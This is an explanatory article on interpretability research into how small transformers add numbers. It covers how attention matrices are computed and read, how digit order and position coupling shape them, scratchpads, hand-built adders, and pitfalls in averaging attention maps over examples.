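# How attention patterns reveal the algorithms transformers learn for arithmetic

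## What an attention matrix records when a transformer does arithmetic

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and predicts the next one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it is now the standard architecture for large language models. Its central mechanism is attention, which lets each position in the sequence collect information from other positions. Attention is computed by units called heads. For every input, each head produces an attention matrix, a table of weights that records how much each position drew on each position available to it.

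Attention matrices give an unusually direct view of how a network reaches its answer when the sequence is a sum such as 54321+77779=132100. The rules of addition determine which digits affect each part of the result, so a researcher can compare the digits the network attends to with those a given procedure would require. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) uses this sum to illustrate a network with one layer and three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers.

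### The sum as a sequence of tokens

On paper, we add these numbers column by column. A column holds the digits of the same place value in the two operands and the answer, so the units column here holds 1, 9 and 0. A carry is the amount one column passes to the next higher one. Since 1 + 9 = 10, we write 0 in the answer and carry 1 to the tens column, where 2 + 7 + 1 is again 10. All five columns produce a carry, and the last carry becomes the leading 1 of 132100.

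The same sum enters the network as a sequence of 18 tokens, one for each digit and symbol. Quirke and Barez label the digits by place value, starting with 0 for the units digit. The first operand runs from D4 to D0, the second from D′4 to D′0, and the answer from A5 to A0.

Each token first becomes a vector, its embedding. The digit 7 has the same embedding wherever it appears, so all four 7s in 77779 share one. Vaswani and colleagues therefore add a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without it, a head in the first layer could not tell the 7 in the thousands place from the 7 in the tens place.

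The result is the starting point of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has two main parts. Attention heads work in parallel, copying information from some positions to others. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights for all positions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at a position into one score for each vocabulary entry, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Arithmetic needs very few entries. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) uses a vocabulary of 15 for addition. To write a whole answer, the network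 adds its predicted digit to the sequence and repeats the process.

The network predicts the first answer digit at the position of the equals sign. The vector there initially encodes only the equals sign and its position, with nothing about the operands 54321 and 77779. Quirke and Barez point out that attention heads are the only component that can move information between positions, so the MLP cannot fetch the digits, and any information about the operands that the prediction uses must have arrived through attention.

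### How one head computes its weights

A head multiplies the residual vector of each token by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors. The query encodes what the token looks for, the key what it offers for matching, and the value what it hands over when another token attends to it. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, Vaswani and colleagues define attention as

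$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of a query or key vector.

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, and a larger dot product means a better match. Dividing by √d keeps these scores moderate. If the components of the queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, each dot product has variance d. For d = 64, the size in the original transformer, a typical score would be around 8 in magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size leave the softmax with gradients too small for training. Dividing by √64 = 8 reduces the typical score to about 1.

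The causal mask then replaces the score of every later token with minus infinity, because a network learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token in advance. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total. Masked tokens therefore receive a weight of exactly zero, and the weights of the remaining tokens sum to 1.

Take the row of the equals sign, which can see 12 tokens: itself and the 11 before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two ten-thousands digits (the 5 and the first 7) each have a score of 4 after scaling, and that the other ten tokens have a score of 0. Since e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and e⁰ = 1, the total is 2 × 54.6 + 10 × 1 = 119.2, and the weights are

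- 54.6 / 119.2 ≈ 0.458 for each of the two digits
- 1 / 119.2 ≈ 0.008 for each of the other ten tokens

The tokens 5 and 7 together receive about 92% of the attention in the row. The head adds up the value vectors weighted by these proportions, so its output is close to an even blend of the value vectors for 5 and 7. An even blend suits addition because 5 + 7 and 7 + 5 are equal.

Adding the same amount to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax weights, so a weight measures how a token's score compares with the other scores in its row. Rows further down include more tokens, so the same scores give smaller weights. With the same scores of 4 and 0 but 17 visible tokens, each digit of the pair would get 0.44 instead of 0.458. The first token can see only itself, so its weight there is always 1, whatever the head has learned. Because each row must sum to 1, some tokens get weight even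 when none of them is useful to the head.

### Reading the picture

Researchers usually draw an attention matrix as a grid of shaded squares. Each row represents a query token, which receives information, and each column represents a key token, which supplies it. The mask blanks out everything above the main diagonal. The grid for 54321+77779=132100 has 18 rows, which Quirke and Barez number from 0, so the equals sign is in row 11.

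The calculation of a digit appears in the digit's prediction slot, which is the row of the token just before it, rather than in the digit's own row. By the time a digit appears as an input token, the network has already predicted it.

| Row | Token in that row | Digit predicted there | Operand digits in its column | Carry coming in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | = | 1 (A5) | none | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 (A4) | 5 and 7 | 1 |
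| 13 | 3 | 2 (A3) | 4 and 7 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 1 (A2) | 3 and 7 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 (A1) | 2 and 7 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 (A0) | 1 and 9 | 0 |

Row 17, the row of the final 0, plays no part in the answer.

Quirke and Barez checked this correspondence by disabling all the heads in one row at a time and counting the errors in each answer digit. With row 12 disabled, 97 test answers were wrong only in A4, and no other combination of errors occurred more than 7 times. This had to happen in a one-layer network, because no later layer uses what row 12 computed. In a deeper network, a row can also compute information that other rows use later, so the prediction slot may show only the last step of a longer calculation.

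From row 11 down, the strong weights in Quirke and Barez's picture move left to right through both operands at once, forming two parallel diagonal bands whose exact offset depends on the algorithm.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention matrix covers only half of what a head does. Elhage and colleagues divide a head's weights into a QK circuit, which decides where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which decides what it copies from there and writes into the residual stream. For the token in row i, the head's output is

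$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

where x_j is the residual vector at position j, A_ij is the entry of the attention matrix in row i under key j, and W_O and W_V are the learned output and value matrices. The picture displays A. It contains nothing about the product W_O W_V, which is the same for every pair of positions.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying where attention heads look separately from what they copy. They imagine running a network once, saving all its attention matrices, and running it again with those matrices held fixed. In a network without MLPs, the next-token scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the remaining steps only multiply vectors by fixed numbers and add them up.

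Two heads with identical attention matrices can supply different information. Each could put 0.458 on the 5 and 0.458 on the 7, while one supplied what the MLP needs to work out the last digit of 5 + 7 and the other supplied only whether the sum reaches 10. Quirke and Barez could see from their picture of the attention patterns that the network works from the highest digit to the lowest, but they needed further experiments to find out what each head calculates.

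The attention matrix also doesn't show the length of the value vectors. A head can put a large weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, in which case the token adds almost nothing to the head's output. Elhage and colleagues account for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector, to show how large a vector each position contributes.

The labels on an attention matrix identify token positions, but in a network with several layers, the information at each position can change from layer to layer. In the first layer, the key and value of a 7 depend only on the digit and its position. By the second layer, earlier heads may have added information about other tokens to the same residual vector. A later head that attends to the plus sign, for example, may be retrieving information about digits that an earlier head copied there.

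### Why arithmetic suits the method

Ordinary text usually allows many acceptable continuations, and dropping a word from the input often has little effect. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast this with arithmetic, where there is one correct answer and every digit counts. For example, changing 54321 + 77779 to 54320 + 77779 changes the answer from 132100 to 132099, so a change in one input digit alters three output digits. A researcher knows this before looking at the network and can generate as many such pairs as an experiment needs. Zhao and colleagues say they chose arithmetic because its rules are exact and errors can be measured digit by digit during training.

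There are 10 billion possible questions with two five-digit operands, and Quirke and Barez trained their network on 1.8 million of them, less than 0.02%. The network still answers questions in general with low loss, so it must have learned a procedure rather than memorised the sums.

Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so an answer digit can depend on an operand digit only if a chain of attention weights connects the operand digit to the position where the model predicts the answer digit. A missing chain rules out any algorithm that needs it. A large weight is less conclusive, because a head can attend to a token without affecting the answer.

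An attention matrix can still be hard to read. Quirke and Barez trained versions of their model with two, three and four heads. All of them worked, but they focused on the three-head version because its heads had the most distinct patterns. Qiu and colleagues chose their number of heads the same way for a one-layer network that adds five-digit numbers. The published matrices are therefore likely to be clearer than those of a typical network.

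*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks trained on two-digit addition, each with four layers and one head per layer. Both produce correct sums. The ordinary network spreads its attention across nearly all positions, and its matrices are very hard to interpret. Training for the second network also penalised the number of attention links. In this network's first layer, each answer digit attends to the operand digits that belong to it, and the second layer attends to the carry only in sums that have one.

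### Plain and reversed order

The order in which the network writes the answer's digits determines what each row has to do. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) compares the usual order, called plain, with a reversed order that starts from the lowest digit. A training example that reads 128+367=495 in plain order becomes 128+367=594 in reversed order, with the operands unchanged.

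Lee and colleagues argue for writing the answer in reverse because its highest digit can depend on every digit of both operands. For example, 55555+44445 is 100000, but 55555+44444 is 99999, so changing a units digit can change the first digit of the answer. A network that writes in plain order has to compute that first digit at the equals sign, before it has written any of the others. In reversed order, each answer digit needs only the two operand digits in its own column and the carry from the column before. With three-digit operands, the networks stayed at slightly over 85% accuracy in plain order even with 10,000 training examples, while in reversed order they jumped suddenly to near-perfect accuracy at around 2,500.

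Reversing the answer's digits makes each step simpler in principle, but it doesn't always make the step easier to learn. Zhao and colleagues later trained networks of the same size on sums of four numbers, and these networks learned the plain format faster. Even when the answers were reversed, the networks learned the higher digits first.

Knowing which digits each row needs is more useful for reading an attention matrix than knowing how fast the network learned. If the answer to 54321+77779 is written units first, the row of the equals sign needs only the 1 and the 9. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) contains a matrix from a network that adds four-digit numbers in this order. The answer rows attend to the relevant operand digits and, less strongly, to the digits before them. From the second answer digit onwards, the network also needs the carry, which it has to compute from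 the available digits because the sequence does not contain it.

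## Working out in advance which digits the model must attend to

Before training a transformer to add, a researcher can predict much of its attention matrix. The sequence format fixes the position of every digit, and the algorithm determines which of those digits each answer digit depends on, so together they determine which entries of the matrix should be large. Because different algorithms can give the same correct sums, it makes sense to prepare a separate prediction for each plausible one. Making these predictions in advance allows the results to contradict them, which is useful because almost any striking pattern can be explained after the fact.

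For each answer digit, the analyst lists the row that predicts it, the operand digits in the same column, and the tokens that show whether a carry comes in.

### Diagonals in plain order

Suppose both operands have n digits. Number the tokens from 0, and number the columns from 0 as well, starting with the units. The first operand occupies positions 0 to n−1, the plus sign position n, the second operand positions n+1 to 2n, and the equals sign position 2n+1. In plain order every number starts with its highest digit, so the three digits of column i stand at

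- n−1−i in the first operand
- 2n−i in the second operand
- 3n+2−i in the answer.

The network predicts the answer digit one token earlier, in row 3n+1−i. The distances from that row back to the two operand digits are

$$(3n+1-i)-(n-1-i)=2n+2$$
$$(3n+1-i)-(2n-i)=n+1$$

The column number i cancels out, so for every digit it predicts, the network needs the tokens 2n+2 and n+1 places back (12 and 6 for five-digit operands). In 54321+77779, row 12 needs tokens 0 and 6 (the 5 and the first 7), row 13 needs tokens 1 and 7, and so on down to row 16. Each step down the grid moves both targets one square to the right, so the marked squares form two parallel diagonals.

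The row of the equals sign, row 11, doesn't fit the pattern, because no operand has a digit in the answer's leading column. The plus sign is six places back, and twelve places back is before the start of the sequence. A head that always attends six places back would put weight on the plus sign in this row, even though the sign carries no information about the sum.

### Anti-diagonals when only the answer is reversed

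Reversing the answer leaves the operands where they were, but the network now predicts column i in row 2n+1+i. As it moves on to higher columns, the row number rises while the operand positions fall. The distance between them changes at every step, but their sum doesn't:

$$(2n+1+i)+(n-1-i)=3n$$
$$(2n+1+i)+(2n-i)=4n+1$$

For five-digit operands, row plus position is 15 for the first operand and 21 for the second, so the marked squares now form two anti-diagonals, running from upper right to lower left. In the four-digit network whose matrix appears in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, the same formulas give sums of 12 and 17.

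Reversing the operands as well restores the diagonals. The digits of column i are then at positions i and n+1+i, which are 2n+1 and n tokens before the prediction slot (11 and 5 for five-digit operands).

Small changes in format move these lines. An extra start token raises every position by one, which adds 2 to the sums of positions but doesn't change the distances between them. If the operands differ in length and the shorter one isn't padded with zeros, the distances vary between examples.

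### What the carry adds to the list

A column whose two digits add up to 10 or more always produces a carry, and one that adds up to 8 or less never does. A column that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. In 445+555, the tens and hundreds columns both add up to 9, so the carry from the units passes through both and the answer is 1000.

In plain order, the model therefore needs all six operand digits of 445+555 at the equals sign to predict the leading 1. Later rows can sometimes use the higher digits already written. The leading 1 means that the hundreds column produced a carry, and since 4 + 5 is only 9, that column must also have received one. But this shortcut works only for columns that add up to 9. In 345+255=600, the hundreds digits add up to 5, and a leading 0 is compatible with either 5 or 6 in the hundreds place, so the model has to attend to the tens, which add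 up to 9, and then to the units.

Long chains of this kind are rare in random sums. Only 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, so the next lower column alone determines the carry nine times out of ten, and three such columns in a row occur at a given place once in a thousand sums. A network can therefore score well on a random test without handling long chains. In the five-digit adder that Qiu and colleagues examined, each head concentrates on only three adjacent digits, which they consider too few for cascading carries.

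When the network writes the units first, it can work out the carry from the previous column alone. Let a and b be that column's operand digits and c the answer digit already written there. Column addition means that a + b + carry in = c + 10 × carry out, and so

$$a+b-c = 10\times\text{carry out}-\text{carry in}$$

The right-hand side is 9 or 10 if the column sends a carry, and 0 or −1 if it doesn't. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to build an adder by hand. The digit c is also easy to find because it is the last digit written, so it is the token at the position that makes the next prediction.

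The table lists the tokens needed for 445+555 in both orders. The operand digits are at positions 0 to 2 and 4 to 6 in either order.

| Answer digit | Operand digits in its column | Plain order: row | Plain order: tokens for the carry | Answer reversed: row | Answer reversed: tokens for the carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thousands) | none | 7 | 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6 | 10 | 0, 4, 10 (4 + 5 − 0 = 9, carry) |
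| 0 (hundreds) | 0, 4 | 8 | 1, 5, 2, 6 | 9 | 1, 5, 9 (4 + 5 − 0 = 9, carry) |
| 0 (tens) | 1, 5 | 9 | 2, 6 | 8 | 2, 6, 8 (5 + 5 − 0 = 10, carry) |
| 0 (units) | 2, 6 | 10 | none | 7 | none |

The plain-order entries describe an algorithm that works out each carry from the operands alone, without using higher answer digits as a shortcut. When the answer is reversed, no row needs more than five tokens, however long the operands are. In 444+555=999, the tens column would give 4 + 5 − 9 = 0, so there would be no carry.

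The general version for n-digit operands covers all three formats:

| Format | Row for column i | Operand digits of column i | Operand digits of column i−1 | What else the carry may need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3n+1−i | 2n+2 and n+1 back | 2n+1 and n back | lower columns, if column i−1 adds up to 9 |
| Answer reversed | 2n+1+i | row + position = 3n and 4n+1 | row + position = 3n+1 and 4n+2 | the row's own token |
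| Everything reversed | 2n+1+i | 2n+1 and n back | 2n+2 and n+1 back | the row's own token |

Reading the attention pattern requires knowing the digit order, because plain order and full reversal produce the same four diagonals with their roles exchanged. In a five-digit adder, a diagonal 12 tokens back marks the digits to be added if the numbers are in plain order, but the source of the carry if they are all reversed.

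### Other algorithms, other pictures

School arithmetic shouldn't be the only source of candidate algorithms. When Zhao and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the networks learned the units digit early and the others from the highest digit down. This is a reason to consider other methods, although the order in which a network learns digits doesn't show how it computes them.

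One alternative for units-first addition is to ignore the written answer and work out each carry afresh from the operands. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) gives the list of positions that output digit i then requires, counting from 1 and with l-digit numbers:

$$\sigma(i)=(1,\dots,i,\;l+2,\dots,l+1+i)$$

To produce output digit i, the model must attend to all the digits of both operands up to and including column i. The first output digit needs 2 tokens and the fifth needs 10. In the attention matrix, these positions form two triangles instead of two narrow bands.

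*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes another method for reversed digits. Counting columns from 1 at the units, it computes

$$c_i=(x_i+y_i-z_i)\bmod 10,\qquad x_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}a_j\,10^{\,j-i}$$

where y_i is the same sum over the digits of b, and z_i the same sum over the answer digits already written. Each lower column counts a tenth as much as the one above it. For the hundreds digit of 445+555, this gives 4.45 + 5.55 − 0.00 = 10.00, and so 0. The carry takes care of itself.

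We expect such a network's attention to be strongest at the current column and to fall by a factor of ten with each token further back. A softmax produces this pattern if the scores drop by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 per token. One entry to AdderBoard, a contest Papailiopoulos maintains for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, is a 36-parameter adder built on this principle.

The construction in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* would look quite different. Its scores are all close to zero, so the softmax weights are almost equal, and the tenfold steps show only in the slight differences between them. The network also gathers each x_i at the position of the operand digit a_i. In the second layer, the answer row fetches the finished x_i and y_i from just two operand positions, so that layer's matrix would have the same thin bands as in an adder that reads single digits.

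The list of dependencies therefore translates directly into squares on the grid only for a one-layer network. With more layers, the researcher also has to decide where the network might store each intermediate result.

### Position coupling: a hand-built adder and a trained one

A standard position code gives every token its own number, so the network has to learn from examples which tokens belong to the same column. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) hypothesises that this is a bigger obstacle than the addition itself. Standard transformers struggled with multi-digit addition even when numbers were written lowest digit first and there were several million training examples. Giving digits of the same place value the same position embedding improved generalisation to numbers of 100 or more digits.

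Cho and colleagues independently developed a similar method called position coupling. They pad the numbers with zeros, reverse only the answer, and put a dollar sign at both ends, so that 653+49=702 becomes $653+049=2070$. In their example, the hundreds, tens and units digits of both operands get the position numbers 6, 7 and 8. The answer digits 2, 0, 7 and 0 get 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the plus and equals signs get 9. During training, the numbering starts at a random value so that the network also learns the high position numbers it will need for longer sums.

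When the model predicts the 7 in the answer, the attention row belongs to the preceding 0, which has position number 7. The digits to add are the 6 and the 0 with position number 6, one lower than the row's own. The carry depends on the 5, the 4 and the written 0, all with position number 7, and 5 + 4 − 0 = 9 means there is a carry. The answer digit is therefore 6 + 0 + 1 = 7. The whole table of dependencies reduces to attending to digits with the row's own position number and digits with the number one lower.

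To prove that one layer with two heads can do this, Cho and colleagues wrote down suitable weights. The first head splits its attention equally among the two digits in the current column and the opening dollar sign, which counts as zero. Multiplying the average by 3 gives the sum of the two digits. The second head splits its attention equally among the dollar sign, the two digits of the previous column and the row's own token, and so obtains a + b + c. The MLP can turn this into a + b − c because c is still available in the residual stream. With d dimensions per token, the construction handles operands of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, a limit that grows exponentially with d.

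If we leave out the dollar sign and count from 0, the first head's remaining squares are where the row and position add up to 3n or 4n+1. The second head's remaining squares are where they add up to 3n+1 or 4n+2, and on the main diagonal. These are the entries derived above for a reversed answer.

They then trained a network of the same size with a standard optimiser on sums of up to five digits, and averaged its attention matrices over 10,000 six-digit sums. The two heads divided the task in the same way: in one, each answer row attended to the two digits needed for the sum without a carry, and in the other, to the three digits needed for the carry. The comparison is unusually strong because the prediction covered every square of the matrices and the network had never trained on six-digit sums. But it tests only where the heads attend, so the trained MLP might still detect the carry by a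 calculation other than a + b − c.

Networks trained with position coupling on sums of up to 30 digits got more than 95% of answers completely right on sums of up to 200 digits (the median over several training runs). Cho and colleagues calculated that a one-layer network without any position information could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

Digit order mattered most for the small networks. One-layer networks generalised almost perfectly with zero-padding and reversed answers, but when no number was reversed, their accuracy fell slightly even on sums of the lengths they were trained on. Six-layer networks did better than the small ones when the format lacked padding or reversal. Cho and colleagues think those formats require a more complicated algorithm, which a larger network learns more easily. The model must attend to more tokens when the digits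 are in plain order, which fits this explanation.

### An adder with five parameters

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) presents a much smaller hand-built network. An AI agent designed it for AdderBoard in eight minutes, using only the task's rules. It has one layer, two heads and five parameters, and it was correct on all 10,010 test additions with each of three random seeds.

The input consists of the digits a₀ to a₉, a 0 as separator, the digits b₀ to b₉, and another 0. The network appends the answer digits as it generates them. The carry passes from each digit pair to the next, so a₀ has to be the units digit, and all three numbers are written from the least significant digit to the most significant. According to the general table, for fully reversed ten-digit numbers the model should attend to the tokens 21 and 10 positions back.

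The network's fixed position code repeats every 11 tokens. Since a₀ is at position 0 and b₀ at position 11, the two digits of every pair have the same code, and so does the answer digit in their column. This has the same effect as position coupling, without anyone assigning the position numbers. But the match depends on the length of the operands. With nine-digit numbers and one separator, the digits of a pair would be 10 tokens apart and their codes would no longer match.

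Row 21+i predicts the answer digit of column i. One head attends to the tokens whose code is one step ahead of the row's own, which are the digits a_i and b_i. The other head attends to the tokens with the same code as the row, which are the previous pair and the previous output digit. Ganesan gives its result as (s − o)/3, where s is the sum of the previous pair and o the output digit. It is 3 or 10/3 if there is a carry, and 0 or −1/3 if there isn't, so a threshold at 1.5 separates the two cases. The score for each possible digit k is then

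$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{10}\,(\text{sum of the current pair}+\text{carry}-k)\right)$$

which is highest when k is the last digit of the total. For 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, the digit 0 gets the maximum score of 1.

Using zeros as separators solves the problem of the attention band extending past the operands. In the first answer row, the carry head attends only to the two separators, so it outputs no carry. In the last row, the other head attends to the same two tokens and adds 0 + 0.

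The five counted parameters are the angle 2π/10, the sharpness of the attention, the sharpness and threshold of the carry gate, and a factor of 2 that turns a pair's average into its sum. AdderBoard's rules exclude fixed position codes from the count and require the carry to arise through the generated digits, without a separate variable in the program. Much of the algorithm is therefore in the uncounted position code and the format. The example is useful for reading attention matrices because the bands and the algorithm behind them are both known exactly.

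### Keeping the number of tokens constant

The number of tokens a step needs also affects whether a network can handle inputs longer than those it trained on. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, study tasks in which each prediction depends on k earlier tokens scattered among irrelevant ones. They prove that an idealised attention model trained on short sequences works on longer ones if k does not grow with sequence length. The proof also assumes locality, which real networks typically violate, but an idealised form of position coupling removes the need for this assumption. In their experiments on synthetic tasks, generalisation to longer inputs improved steadily as they reduced k.

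Adding two numbers starting with the units digit meets this condition, with at most five tokens per digit, but adding m numbers doesn't, because every column contains m digits. Later in 2024, the group behind position coupling addressed this problem in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024). They give the network a scratchpad, where it writes intermediate results before the final answer.

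They introduce the idea with parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A direct answer depends on every bit. With a scratchpad, the network writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, which turns 0101 into 0110. Each new bit depends only on one bit of the question and the last bit written. Combined with position coupling, the scratchpad gave near-perfect results on strings of up to 100 bits.

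For addition, the scratchpad holds the running total, with each number in reverse. The problem 57+48+96 becomes

057+048+096=000>750>501>102

where 750, 501 and 102 stand for 57, 105 and 201. To predict the units digit of the final total directly, the network would need the 7, the 8 and the 6. With the running total it needs only the 6 from 096 and the 5 from 501. The next digit also needs a carry, which those two digits and the written 1 determine (6 + 5 − 1 = 10). The number of tokens per step stays the same whether there are three operands or thirty.

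Each token now has two position numbers, one for the digit's place value and one that matches each operand with its running total. The attention pattern follows from the format, as it did for two operands. Counting tokens from 0, rows 23, 24 and 25 predict the digits 1, 0 and 2 of the final total. To predict them, the model must attend to tokens 10, 9 and 8 from the last operand, which is in plain order, and tokens 20, 21 and 22 from the previous total, which is reversed. The operand digits form a short anti-diagonal where the row and token numbers add up to 33, and the digits of the running total form a diagonal 3 tokens back. Earlier operands also produce short anti-diagonals, while the diagonal continues through the whole scratchpad.

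Cho and colleagues trained networks on sums of 2 to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each. With the scratchpad and position coupling, two-layer networks with two heads per layer reached a median accuracy of at least 90% at every size tested, up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Without a scratchpad, accuracy was close to zero outside the training range. The averaged attention matrices of a one-layer, four-head network with a scratchpad contained the expected short anti-diagonal and long diagonal. A six-layer network that added eleven numbers without a scratchpad had a head whose attention matrix contained eleven anti-diagonals, one for each number.

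## Choosing the examples and averaging the attention matrices

A prediction derived from the format, such as an anti-diagonal where row and position add up to 15, applies to every sum of a given length, whereas a single attention matrix belongs to one sum. Researchers therefore often average a head's matrices over many examples. In the resulting mean attention map, each square contains

$$\bar A_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}A^{(n)}_{ij}$$

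where $A^{(n)}_{ij}$ is the weight that row i gives to token j in example n. Each row of the mean still sums to 1. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), which examines small transformers on polynomial tasks, gives the usual reason for averaging over a batch: "to highlight stable routing structure".

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write all examples in the same layout, or match their tokens by role.
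2. Choose the examples and record the selection rule.
3. Average the matrices of each head separately.
4. Measure how much each square varies between examples.
5. Look at single matrices, including some from runs the model got wrong.

Averaging each head separately matters because heads often perform different parts of the computation. In Quirke and Barez's five-digit adder, the three heads attend to any given digit pair in three different rows, so an average over heads would merge their bands into one.

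### Matching tokens by position or by role

Averaging attention matrices is meaningful only if each square represents the same relation in every example. In 7+12= the token at position 4 is the equals sign, but in 123+45= it is an operand digit, so row 4 of the average would mix a position where the model predicts an answer digit with one where it doesn't. Padding with zeros solves this. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) pads both factors of a multiplication to four digits and the product to eight, so every place value has a fixed position.

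Some tasks are designed so that tokens change position between examples. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a network on sequences such as c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19, with padding tokens in random places so that it could not rely on fixed positions. If a head always put all its attention on the value of b, and that value appeared equally often at four different positions, averaging by position would give each position 0.25, as if the head were spreading its attention. Labelling the token "value of the first operand" in every example and averaging by label would give 1.

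*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full alignment, where all examples come from one template, from partial alignment, where only certain roles recur. For inputs of varying length, the paper uses a schema, which assigns labels to spans of tokens. "War" and "Black Plague" can then both be labelled as the subject of a sentence, although one is longer. The paper uses schemas to measure how strongly connections inside a model affect its output, but the labels also work for attention maps. We add the weights of key tokens that share a label, and average the rows of query tokens that share a label. If every token has a label, each row of the smaller map still sums to 1. Longer spans can receive more weight just because they contain more tokens. For example, a head that attends evenly to ten tokens gives 0.3 to a three-digit operand and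 0.1 to a one-digit operand.

### One sum, a thousand sums or the rare ones

Quirke and Barez's picture shows the attention weights for a single sum, 54321+77779. A reader can check each weight against the digits, but all five columns produce a carry, so the picture can't show whether the heads behave differently without one. Exoo and colleagues also print the matrices of a single sequence, and state that the behaviour is the same for all sequences and training runs. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) prints matrices for a batch of random samples, all at the same output step, so readers have less reason to suspect that the examples were hand-picked.

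Other studies average over many examples. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) uses the whole test set for one-layer networks that add three-digit numbers. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 examples held out of training, which is plenty for measuring common behaviour. An attention weight lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. The standard error of a mean over 1,000 random examples is therefore at most 0.5/√1000 ≈ 0.016, compared with at most 0.05 for 100 examples.

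Random samples are much less useful for rare cases. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) put the frequency of the deepest carry cascades in ten-digit sums at about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about three quarters of random samples of 1,000 sums would contain none. Even in a sample of 10,000, the three expected cases would barely change the mean. Quirke and colleagues generated more such sums for training by altering digits of one operand so that the chosen columns add up to 9, and the same method works for choosing examples to average. But a mean over a sample with added rare cases doesn't represent random sums, so it's best to average the rare cases separately.

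### Keeping only correct answers

Researchers often discard the runs in which the model was wrong. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied pretrained language models with 100 prompts per arithmetic operator, and kept only prompts the models completed correctly, to reduce noise and isolate the components responsible for correct answers. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn how a model succeeds, because failed runs may not follow the same procedure and would obscure it. The filter can remove many examples when a model is less accurate, but it would remove none for the multiplication network of Bai and colleagues, which is always right.

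Suppose a head puts all its weight on the right digit in 60% of runs, and the model answers all of these correctly. In the other 40%, the head puts no weight on that digit and the model guesses, with a 10% chance of success. Accuracy is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 64%. The mean weight on the right digit is 0.60/0.64 ≈ 94% among the correct runs, compared with 60% across all runs.

In general, if the head succeeds in a share p of the runs and a guess succeeds with probability g, the correct-only mean is

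$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,g}$$

The correct-only mean gets closer to 1 as lucky guesses become rarer, whatever the value of p. In Llama3-8B, one of the models Nikankin and colleagues studied, each number up to 1,000 is a single token. If a blind guess succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a head that finds the right token in only 20% of runs would have a correct-only mean of 99.6%.

It is therefore better to publish separate maps for correct and incorrect runs, along with the accuracy. The table compares the head above with one that also succeeds in 60% of runs, but whose success is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

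| Mean weight on the right digit | All runs | Correct runs | Incorrect runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right whenever the head succeeds, and otherwise guesses | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0 |
| The head's success is unrelated to the answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The mean over all runs doesn't distinguish the two heads, but the comparison does. In the bottom row, the errors must have another source.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, provide evidence from a language task that studying a model's correct runs reveals little about its errors. The task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They tested circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers propose as the explanation of a behaviour. Under their main test, four circuits for the language model GPT-2 small gave the same name as the full model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts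 the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Restoring omitted attention heads to one circuit raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct prompts by only 0.41 percentage points. An analysis of correct runs alone could easily dismiss these heads, because they hardly mattered in those runs.

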